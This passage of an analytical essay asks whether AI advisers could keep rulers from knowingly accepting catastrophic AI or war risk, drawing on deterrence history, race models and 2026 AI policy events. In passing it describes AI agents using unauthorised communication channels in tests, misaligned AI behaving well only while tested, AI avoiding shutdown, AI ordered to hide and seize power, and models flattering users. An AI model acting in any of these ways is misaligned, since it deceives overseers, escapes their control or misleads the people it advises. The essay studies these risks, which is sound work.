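These calculations are useful only to a ruler who has some idea of the probability of disaster, and experts' estimates differ widely. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In a larger survey a year later, the median estimate was 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative and expected people to keep control of AI, much as they have with other technologies. Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a model in which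 the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%.

An honest adviser should explain that these people are not all answering the same question. Amodei's 25% could cover many kinds of disaster, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean extinction. The surveys covered the long-run effects of AI in general. A ruler needs to know the chance of losing control of a particular system deployed on a particular date, and no survey gives that.

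The adviser could then explain why the experts disagree. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them may have overlooked a serious argument, or they may have seen little reason to read about a danger they already doubted.

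Whether the disagreement matters depends on how much risk the ruler would accept. A ruler who would accept at most a 0.7% risk has reason to stop under every estimate above except the most sceptical, while one who would accept up to 54% will go ahead unless Yudkowsky and Soares are close to right.

Even a small chance that the pessimists are right can matter. Suppose a ruler is 90% confident in experts who put the risk at 0.1%, and gives a 10% chance to experts who put it at 25%. The overall risk is

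0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 2.6%.

If this ruler will accept at most a 2% risk, the right decision is to refuse, even though the ruler mostly agrees with the optimists. A careless adviser might report only the majority view and lead the ruler to accept the risk.

Tests could reduce the disagreement. In Bostrom's model with the seven starting values, the average risk is 50%. He assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If the system passes one test, a ruler should lower the estimate from 50% to about 20%. If it fails, the estimate should rise to about 80%. Real tests may be less informative, because a misaligned AI that recognises a test could behave well until it is over. But the adviser can recommend a test without first deciding which experts are right. In Bostrom's model, a single test could change the decision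 of any ruler whose limit is between 20% and 80%.

Rulers may still get different advice from their AI models. Goldhaber warns in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* that models may differ in their views and in how much risk they tolerate. Some groups would then follow a cautious adviser while others raced ahead.

### What leaders did in 2026

The people who run AI companies already know most of these arguments. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as the "trap", according to Quartz. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American competition law might forbid such an agreement.

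In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to control the results. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

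The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had used unauthorised communication channels during security tests. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the company later paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. The pause is better evidence of real concern than a speech, because delay costs an AI company money. But it was much shorter than the pauses of months or years that are often best in Bostrom's models.

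In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should slow down whenever safety measures can't keep up, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and asked for exemptions from competition law so that companies could coordinate.

Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains why Amodei changed his mind about a pause. When others proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because AI models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive people in serious ways. Now researchers have real failures to study. Amodei may have changed his mind only partly because he saw more danger. In Bostrom's terms, he had also raised his estimate of r, the safety that a delay would add. An adviser could make the same argument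 to a ruler who already accepts that AI is dangerous but sees no point in waiting.

Amodei's rivals mostly agreed with him in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster.

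It is hard to tell how much weight to give this agreement. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping work, and a company can safely praise a slowdown that depends on its competitors slowing down too. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". If people think a warning serves the interests of whoever gives it, they will learn little about the danger from it, even if it is sincere.

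The US and Chinese governments took a smaller step after Trump and Xi met in September, agreeing to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue".

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted neither country to have illusions about their differences. Such talks make sense for two selfish governments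 that both fear an accident, though it is much easier for them to agree to exchange warnings than to slow down.

The events of 2026 fit several explanations of why leaders keep building. A chief executive who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 2% will continue, and so will one who puts it at 25% and would accept 30%. A good adviser might change the first one's mind, but the second already takes the danger seriously. An outsider who sees only what the two companies do can't tell which executive is which, and public statements help only if honest.

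Amodei is the clearest case of a leader who develops AI despite knowing the danger. He gave his 25% estimate in 2025 while his company was building some of the world's most capable AI. He has long argued that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. So we can't tell from his conduct what he would do if he had no rivals, like the ruler alone on the ice.

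## When do rulers run the risk knowingly?

Rulers accepted known dangers long before AI existed, and the best-studied cases concern war. They may do so because the danger is useful in bargaining, because they fear a rival will get ahead, because they have little left to lose, or because they care about something more than survival. An adviser who only corrects mistakes may not help in these cases, because the ruler may not have made any.

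### Using danger to win a concession

A country gains little by threatening nuclear war over a modest demand, because its rival knows that carrying out the threat would be suicide. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described an alternative he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat tells his companion to row or he will drown them both, the companion won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, the companion may row to make him stop, because the boat could tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

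A made-up example shows why a well-informed leader might do this. One leader wants another to remove some missiles. Removing them would cost the second leader 4, and a war would cost each of them 100. If the first leader creates a probability q of accidental war, the second does better to give way once 100q is more than 4, so q must be above 4%. The first leader loses 5 if the missiles stay, and thinks there is an even chance that his opponent is too stubborn to give way at any risk. On average, the threat then costs him

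½ × [100q + 5(1 − q)],

which is less than 5 as long as q is below about 5.3%. So he might create a 5% risk, and the overall chance of war would be 2.5%. Neither leader has misjudged anything.

An adviser could still help if the first leader had misjudged q. If q is really 20%, the threat leaves him 12 worse off on average, and he should drop it. But if q is really 1%, the threat is too weak to work, and an honest adviser might have to tell him to increase the risk. Schelling's strategy assumes that war could easily start without anyone deciding on it, as a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out.

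### Cuba, October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy decided against an immediate air strike and sent warships to stop further deliveries, while his forces prepared to invade. He knew that a clash could lead to nuclear war. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also taken a risk by sending the missiles in secret. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a two-sided game of chicken played over time. This fits the facts better than a model of a single threat, because each leader was frightening the other.

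On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy had been running a larger risk than he knew. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the force in Cuba also had nuclear weapons for battlefield use: 80 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American intelligence detected none of these weapons. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" on the island, when there were 43,000 troops. Some of these troops had nuclear cruise missiles within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

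Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders had permission to fire these weapons on their own authority. A draft order would have allowed this if the Americans attacked and the commanders couldn't reach Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who had helped plan the operation, said that commanders received the same permission orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use of nuclear weapons without its order. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that Moscow feared its commanders would fire, and concludes that they very probably would have done so if American troops had landed. The commanders might have obeyed the ban, but a landing would not have been worth the risk.

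Also on 27 October, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the navy's plan to signal to submarines with practice depth charges, but he does not seem to have known that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine surfaced that night with its batteries exhausted, and American planes flew over it with searchlights and fired cannon past it.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive notes that none of the men who described the order had been on the conning tower to hear it. Arkhipov was there, but his only known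 public account does not discuss nuclear weapons, so the details remain uncertain.

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev knowingly risked a clash that might escalate. Kennedy did not know that troops invading Cuba could face battlefield nuclear weapons, and neither man knew what was happening aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Khrushchev knew about the battlefield weapons. Revealing them might have deterred an invasion, but Kennedy could then have demanded their removal too, and in early November Moscow still planned to leave them in Cuba.

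Better advice could have corrected part of Kennedy's ignorance. By 25 October American photographs showed Luna launchers, which could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, but military planners discounted the nuclear warheads. An adviser who took that threat seriously would have given even a selfish president a strong reason not to invade. The same advice probably wouldn't have persuaded him to call off the warships, because they were partly meant to frighten Khrushchev.

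Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wanted Khrushchev to be ready to go much further. In a letter dated 26 October, which the Kennedy Library publishes as *Fidel Castro's Letter*, he predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely from the air. If the Americans invaded instead, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". The Wilson Center's summary of the *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) describes the action he proposed as a retaliatory nuclear strike. Khrushchev took it as a proposal to strike first and replied, in a letter quoted by National Review, that this would be "the start of a thermonuclear world war".

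Khrushchev understood Castro correctly, since Castro was proposing to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. Blight and Lang (2018), in *Dark Beyond Darkness*, quote Castro telling the Soviet ambassador that "under certain circumstances" they should not wait for the enemy to strike first with nuclear weapons.

### Why rivals fail to make a deal

A settlement would usually spare both sides the losses of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational rivals sometimes fail to find one. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker. Any deal that gives the stronger country land worth between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

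One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that its rival doesn't, and may gain by lying about them. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not let Austria crush Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia, and a Russian government that was only bluffing would have given the same warning. Germany also hid how firmly it supported Austria, so Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Mobilising an army is more convincing than talking, but it can cause the war both sides want to avoid.

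Better judgment can solve part of this problem. Fearon gives three reasons why governments may disagree about who would win a war: emotional bias, the complexity of military questions, and secrets. Good advisers could reduce the disagreement due to bias and complexity, even if each side consulted its own. But they could not make a government share its secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought each side had an even chance. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians by showing them its war plans.

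The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, in which rivals would all gain from an agreement but cannot trust one another to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, even though each understands the other perfectly.

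A change in power can create the same problem. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, land yields one unit of income a year for ten years. A declining country has a 70% chance of winning a war for the land this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on. War costs each side one unit, and the winner keeps all the income.

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is one unit. After that, the rival only has to offer what the declining country could get by fighting from weakness, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1, or 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8, so the declining country attacks. Both countries would do better if the declining one received 0.65 a year for all ten years, because it would get 6.5 instead of 6 and its rival would get 3.5 instead of 2. But once the rival was stronger, it would have no reason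 to keep giving that much.

Neither country has made a mistake, so an adviser cannot prevent this war with a better forecast. An adviser could even cause it by pointing out the coming change to a ruler who hadn't noticed. Fearon suggests that the rising country may be able to prevent an attack by giving up some of what is making it stronger. For AI, that might mean handing over computer chips or shutting them down, and the other side would want proof that this had been done.

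*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both obstacles, especially commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Knowing a rival's progress

Even without war, rivalry can make people accept danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

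Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe and successful AI would be as bad as a disaster.

The teams all know exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives some results.

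| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because teams can use it to see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut would change the result, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes an 80% risk of disaster.

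This is a serious warning about AI advisers, since one that understands the danger of AI will probably also be good at estimating rivals' progress. But an adviser could also help reduce enmity. A ruler who thinks a rival's success would be as bad as human extinction may be wrong about what the rival would do with AI. If an adviser corrected that mistake on both sides and enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the risk in the model for two teams that know each other's capabilities would fall from 67% to 42% when μ is 1. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams may need to agree to stop racing.

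Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, describes a different race, which could begin after researchers have learned to build obedient AI. In it, several governments or companies have AI that can improve itself. Any of them could order its AI to hide, grow stronger and take over, and the first to do so would probably win. They are in the same position as the gunslingers, but there are more of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of giving that order each year, the chance that at least one would give it within ten years would be about 40% with five holders and 87% with twenty.

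Critics of this scenario doubt that attacking would be so much easier than defending. They add that if one sudden attack could defeat everyone, whoever got such AI first could probably have used the same advantage to stop others from getting it. The nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Herd thinks a handful of governments might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely. He hopes that leaders who speak to a superhuman AI will understand the danger, agree to stop the spread of such systems and share the benefits widely.

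Goldhaber is more hopeful about agreement. If governments trusted one another's advisers, each would know that its rivals had received the same warning, and that those rivals knew it had been warned too. The advisers could also recommend hardware and institutions that let governments check on one another.

Shared advice may be enough if each government prefers to hold back as long as the others do. Fearon thinks a few states could easily solve that problem by talking. But if each would rather attack while the others hold back, shared advice only gives them good reason to fear each other. Governments then need Goldhaber's checks as well.

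Fear of misaligned AI can make rivals prefer mutual restraint, because whoever wins the race might lose everything too. Making AI reliably obedient removes that reason to hold back, so it could make agreement harder unless governments have already set up a way to check on one another.

### Rulers with little left to lose

Fearon leaves out leaders who gain from war while others suffer the harm, though he considers them very important in practice. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke examined one such case in 1994. If voters will remove a leader for losing a war, a leader who is already losing has a reason to fight on, because only victory can keep him in office. Downs and Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection".

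In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans studied what happens to leaders after defeat. Democratic leaders usually lose office but keep their lives and freedom, and highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. Goemans argued that leaders of regimes in between risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so a ruinous one is hardly worse for them.

Suppose victory is worth W to someone, a settlement S and a ruinous defeat D. Fighting on is worthwhile for that person if the chance of victory is above

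(S − D)/(W − D).

Suppose victory is worth 10 to a country, a bad settlement −10 and ruin −100. The country should fight on only if its chance of victory is above 82%. For a ruler who expects prison after a settlement, the values might be 10, −50 and −55. That ruler should fight on if the chance of victory is above 8%.

Germany in the First World War is one of Goemans's main cases. In January 1917 its leaders decided to let submarines sink ships without warning, though they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did in April. In 1918 General Erich Ludendorff staked Germany's remaining strength on an offensive in France. Prince Max of Baden recalled that when he asked what would happen if it failed, Ludendorff answered that Germany would have to perish. After the defeat, Ludendorff fled to Sweden in disguise and the Kaiser went into permanent exile in the Netherlands.

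German leaders also made mistakes that an adviser could have corrected. The navy, for example, had promised that the submarines would force Britain to give in within five months. But an adviser who lowered the estimated chance of victory from 60% to 20% wouldn't have changed the decision of a ruler who needed only an 8% chance to go ahead.

Illness can have the same effect. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal disease might not mind killing everyone else too. Deterrence would do little to stop such a leader.

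For a ruler who fears punishment, the most useful advice might be about a safe way out. If the ruler in the example could settle and retire comfortably abroad, S might rise from −50 to −5, and he would need a 77% chance of victory to justify fighting on. But it is hard to make such an offer believable. President Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria agreed to give him up in 2006, and he later received a fifty-year prison sentence for his part in atrocities in Sierra Leone. That was justice for his victims, but an honest adviser would have to mention it to another ruler offered exile.

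### Ends valued above survival

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits are dangerous in power and may be unusually good at gaining power. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They worry that such people would start more conflicts and act more recklessly with new technology.

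A cruel ruler may still want very much to live. Stalin took great care to protect himself, and an adviser could have appealed to that. The argument for advisers fails completely only when the ruler values revenge or a cause more than survival.

Hitler reached that point in March 1945, when he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, railways and bridges. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, and many local officials did not carry it out, whereas an obedient AI would have.

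In later work, Althaus and several co-authors describe ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. Rulers who talk this way do not always act on it. Mao told a meeting in Moscow in 1957 that if nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. But China had no nuclear weapons then, and he had a reason to seem unafraid of countries that did.

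Castro is harder to judge. Unredacted describes him as ready to sacrifice his country for socialism, and Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev sent to Cuba after the crisis, was taken aback when the Cubans talked of being willing to "die beautifully". The Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62* reports that Castro gave copies of his letter to a French writer, who passed them to a newspaper.

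Yet Castro also wrote in the letter that he feared the Americans might follow an invasion of Cuba with a nuclear first strike against the Soviet Union. If that was likely, striking first could look like self-defence, as it did in Ellsberg's model. An adviser could have questioned this factual belief without asking Castro to care less about socialism. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, it hadn't been worth it.

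In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israelis and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased support for violent opposition, while a painful symbolic concession from the other side reduced it. An adviser that treated every value as having a price could therefore make matters worse.

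Moscow protected itself from Castro by removing its nuclear warheads from Cuba, without changing his mind. Mikoyan had proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons, including the battlefield nuclear ones. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American planes, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. After weeks of talks, Mikoyan realised that Moscow couldn't control its ally. He recommended taking the warheads home and suggested telling the Cubans that an "unpublished law" required it. The last warheads left on 1 December.

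### What could change the ruler's decision?

Advice alone could help most with brinkmanship, because leaders who create a risk on purpose may accidentally make it larger than they intended, as Kennedy did. Advice could also end a race between rivals who wrongly believe that the others would refuse to slow down.

If rivals would gain by cheating, they also need verification that catches violations before they succeed. If a secret AI project needs a year to gain a decisive lead and inspectors usually find such projects within three months, the other side has time to respond. If the project needs only a week, the same inspectors are likely to find it too late. An adviser can help design the checks, but governments have to admit the inspectors.

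Neither advice nor verification would reliably stop a ruler with almost nothing to lose. A safe way out might, but only if someone can guarantee it for the rest of the ruler's life. A ruler who would rather die than give way may refuse even that. Good advice would then be more useful to the officers who must decide whether to obey, and to allies who can still take the weapons away, as Mikoyan could, than to the ruler.

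## Would rulers get sound advice, and would they follow it?

In several of the earlier cases, somebody judged the situation better than the ruler did. Gordievsky never believed in the Western attack that Moscow came to fear from his own service's reports, and Li Wenliang recognised the danger in Wuhan weeks before Beijing warned the public. An AI adviser can improve on this only if its advice is sound and the ruler hears and follows it.

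### Why powerful people hear little bad news

Ordinary rewards can turn employees into yes-men even when they have nothing to fear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a boss who wants to know some quantity, such as the size of a rival's army. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rough estimate and no other way to judge the employee's work, so the boss pays more when the two estimates are close.

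Rewarding employees for matching the boss's estimate works as long as they don't know what the boss thinks. Both estimates should be near the truth, so the best way to match the boss is to find the truth and report it. Suppose the boss guesses that there are 100,000 soldiers and the employee, after careful work, counts 300,000. An employee who doesn't know the boss's guess will report 300,000. One who has heard it will report a number closer to 100,000, and next time will spend less effort counting soldiers and more finding out what the boss believes. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up such rewards and accept less effort in return for honesty.

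In this model the boss should keep quiet until the employee has reported. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses with yes-men usually announce their opinions, perhaps to show dominance or because their own superiors would think less of a boss whose staff disagreed with them. A head of state has no superior but has rivals who would notice a divided cabinet.

Flattery can harm the person who receives it. *Set up for a Fall* (2011), a study of American chief executives, cites earlier research in which managers who flattered a chief executive were more likely to be recommended for a seat on another company's board. The executives who received the most flattery and agreement became overconfident, were slower to change a failing strategy, and were eventually more likely to lose their jobs. A selfish executive therefore has good reason to want honest advice, but may be slower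 than others to notice when it is missing.

Fear makes the problem worse, because a ruler who can force people to show support can't tell whether they mean it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), using the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and Nero believed the praise and decided that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

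Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn this into a model. A ruler is popular with probability p. If he is popular, people show support. If he isn't, they still pretend to support him with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. When the ruler sees a cheering crowd, the chance that he really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

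Suppose a ruler is 40% confident that the public supports him. In a mild regime, where a hostile crowd would still cheer 10% of the time, hearing cheers raises his confidence to 87%. In a harsh regime, where a hostile crowd would cheer 90% of the time, it rises only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing. He can then send out his security forces, perhaps needlessly, or trust the applause and risk being killed. In the model, very repressive rulers send out the forces because they already have them at hand, while moderately repressive ones may take the risk of trusting the applause. Gehlbach and colleagues open with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting cheers, was jeered, and was dead within four days.

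Subordinates may come to believe the good news they pass on. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models people who suffer now from what they expect to happen later, which gives them a motive to ignore bad news. If their colleagues' denial makes disaster more likely, the truth becomes even more painful, and denial spreads. In a hierarchy it spreads downwards from the leader, because the leader's decisions shape everyone else's future. Good's theorem about the value of free evidence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that learning the evidence isn't itself painful. If bad news hurts enough, a ruler may prefer not to hear it even when it would improve the decision.

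### Saddam Hussein and the 2003 invasion

The best-documented case is Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the United States military commissioned the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a two-year study of that government. The researchers interviewed dozens of captured Iraqi leaders and drew on hundreds of thousands of official documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*.

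Saddam did not expect the Americans to march on Baghdad. He thought that France and Russia, which had valuable contracts in Iraq, would prevent a war, and that the American public would not accept heavy casualties. He later told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in prison, that he had expected a few days of air strikes like those of 1998. He even believed that the 1991 war, in which a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, had been good for Iraq.

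Iraq no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Saddam wanted others, especially in the region, to think it might still have them. According to Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), he realised in the last months before the war that this bluff had become too dangerous and decided to cooperate fully with inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him. If an adviser had convinced him a year earlier that the Americans would invade, he might have cooperated in time. The American government might have invaded anyway, but Saddam would have had a better chance of keeping his country and his life.

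Saddam's officials had good reason not to correct him. According to a story the study repeats, his health minister suggested in 1982 that Saddam step aside for a while to help end the war with Iran, and Saddam had him killed. Saddam also kept his officials from sharing information so that none of them could plot against him. Brigadier General Anthony Cucolo, whose staff carried out the research, said in DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* that neither Saddam nor anyone around him clearly understood Iraq's military strength or the threats it faced.

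Once the war began, junior officers told their superiors that all was well, and the superiors passed this on to Saddam. SpaceWar's *Saddam Only Ever Dreamt About WMDs* quotes the study's account of an order given on 30 March 2003, ten days into the invasion and ten days before Baghdad fell. Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq would accept only an "unconditional withdrawal" because it was winning.

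Even with American troops on the outskirts of Baghdad, Saddam worried more about a revolt than about the invasion, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) reports. His fear was reasonable, since rebels had seized most of Iraq's provinces after the 1991 war. But it led him to leave standing bridges that the invaders could use, because he might need them to move troops against an uprising.

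At least one officer did speak up. On 2 April, General Raad al-Hamdani of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, told a meeting in Baghdad that the main American attack was coming from the south-west. The defence minister replied with a message from Saddam that this advance was a trick and the real attack would come from Jordan. Those at the meeting followed Saddam's view. American troops were crossing the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad that day.

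Captured officials had an obvious motive to portray themselves as realists whom a deluded dictator had ignored, and al-Hamdani may have made himself look better in his account. The captured documents make the general picture harder to dismiss. If that picture is right, an adviser who was unafraid to speak would have solved only part of the problem. Saddam heard little bad news because people feared him, but he already had an explanation for the bad news that did reach him.

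### An adviser with no career to protect

An AI adviser has no job, pension or family to lose. It can also read junior officers' reports directly. If reports must pass through five levels of command, and each level passes on bad news 70% of the time, only about 17% of bad news reaches the top. An AI that reads the original reports avoids this loss.

A ruler's AI still depends on what people write. If junior officers know that it reads their reports, they may start lying in the first draft. An AI that studied public opinion in a frightened country would see the same feigned support that the dictator sees. It might learn more from private messages, but the dictator could use the same information to find and arrest his opponents.

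Prendergast's problem can also return when companies train the AI, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers they already agree with, training rewards agreement, just as the boss did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users heavily. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

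In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found that the models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers higher.

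Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* that people who discussed politics with chatbots thought the ones that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were biased. A ruler who tries several advisers and keeps the one that seems fairest may therefore choose a flatterer without realizing it. The participants were ordinary people rather than rulers, and newer models may flatter less. But the preference for agreement comes from the user, so better technology won't necessarily remove it.

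A ruler who wants honesty can run a test that would be hard to run on human advisers. The tester asks two copies of the AI the same question, telling one that the ruler favours a plan and the other that he opposes it. If the answers differ, the AI is telling the ruler what he wants to hear. The ruler can then hide his view when he asks for advice, as Prendergast's boss should. But a minister whose own programme is failing may be the one who chooses the AI, writes its instructions and reports the test results.

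Shulman says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to be suspicious of an answer that favours OpenAI. He thinks the top leaders of a country like China or the United States can avoid this problem, because their political allies or subordinates can build the AI, or at least audit it. The leaders don't need to convince anyone else before they change their own behaviour.

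Allies probably protect a ruler well against sabotage, but less well against flattery, because his most trusted subordinates often depend on his favour. Nobody would have suspected Saddam's son Qusay, who supervised the Republican Guard, of working for the Americans. A ruler would do better with auditors who share his interest in survival but whose careers he can't easily end, such as a foreign ally's experts, though he would have to trust them with his secrets.

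Shulman also worries that regimes will use AI to deceive themselves. A believer might ask an AI for help in staying faithful, and a ruling party might ask for help in keeping its officials loyal, though few people would pay for a service that openly promised to lie to them. Even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, or "truth". If a ruling party measures loyalty and trains an AI to raise the scores, people who sincerely believe the propaganda will score best and be promoted. Mikhail Gorbachev thought much of the Soviet system terrible as he rose to the top of it, and he might never have got there under such a test.

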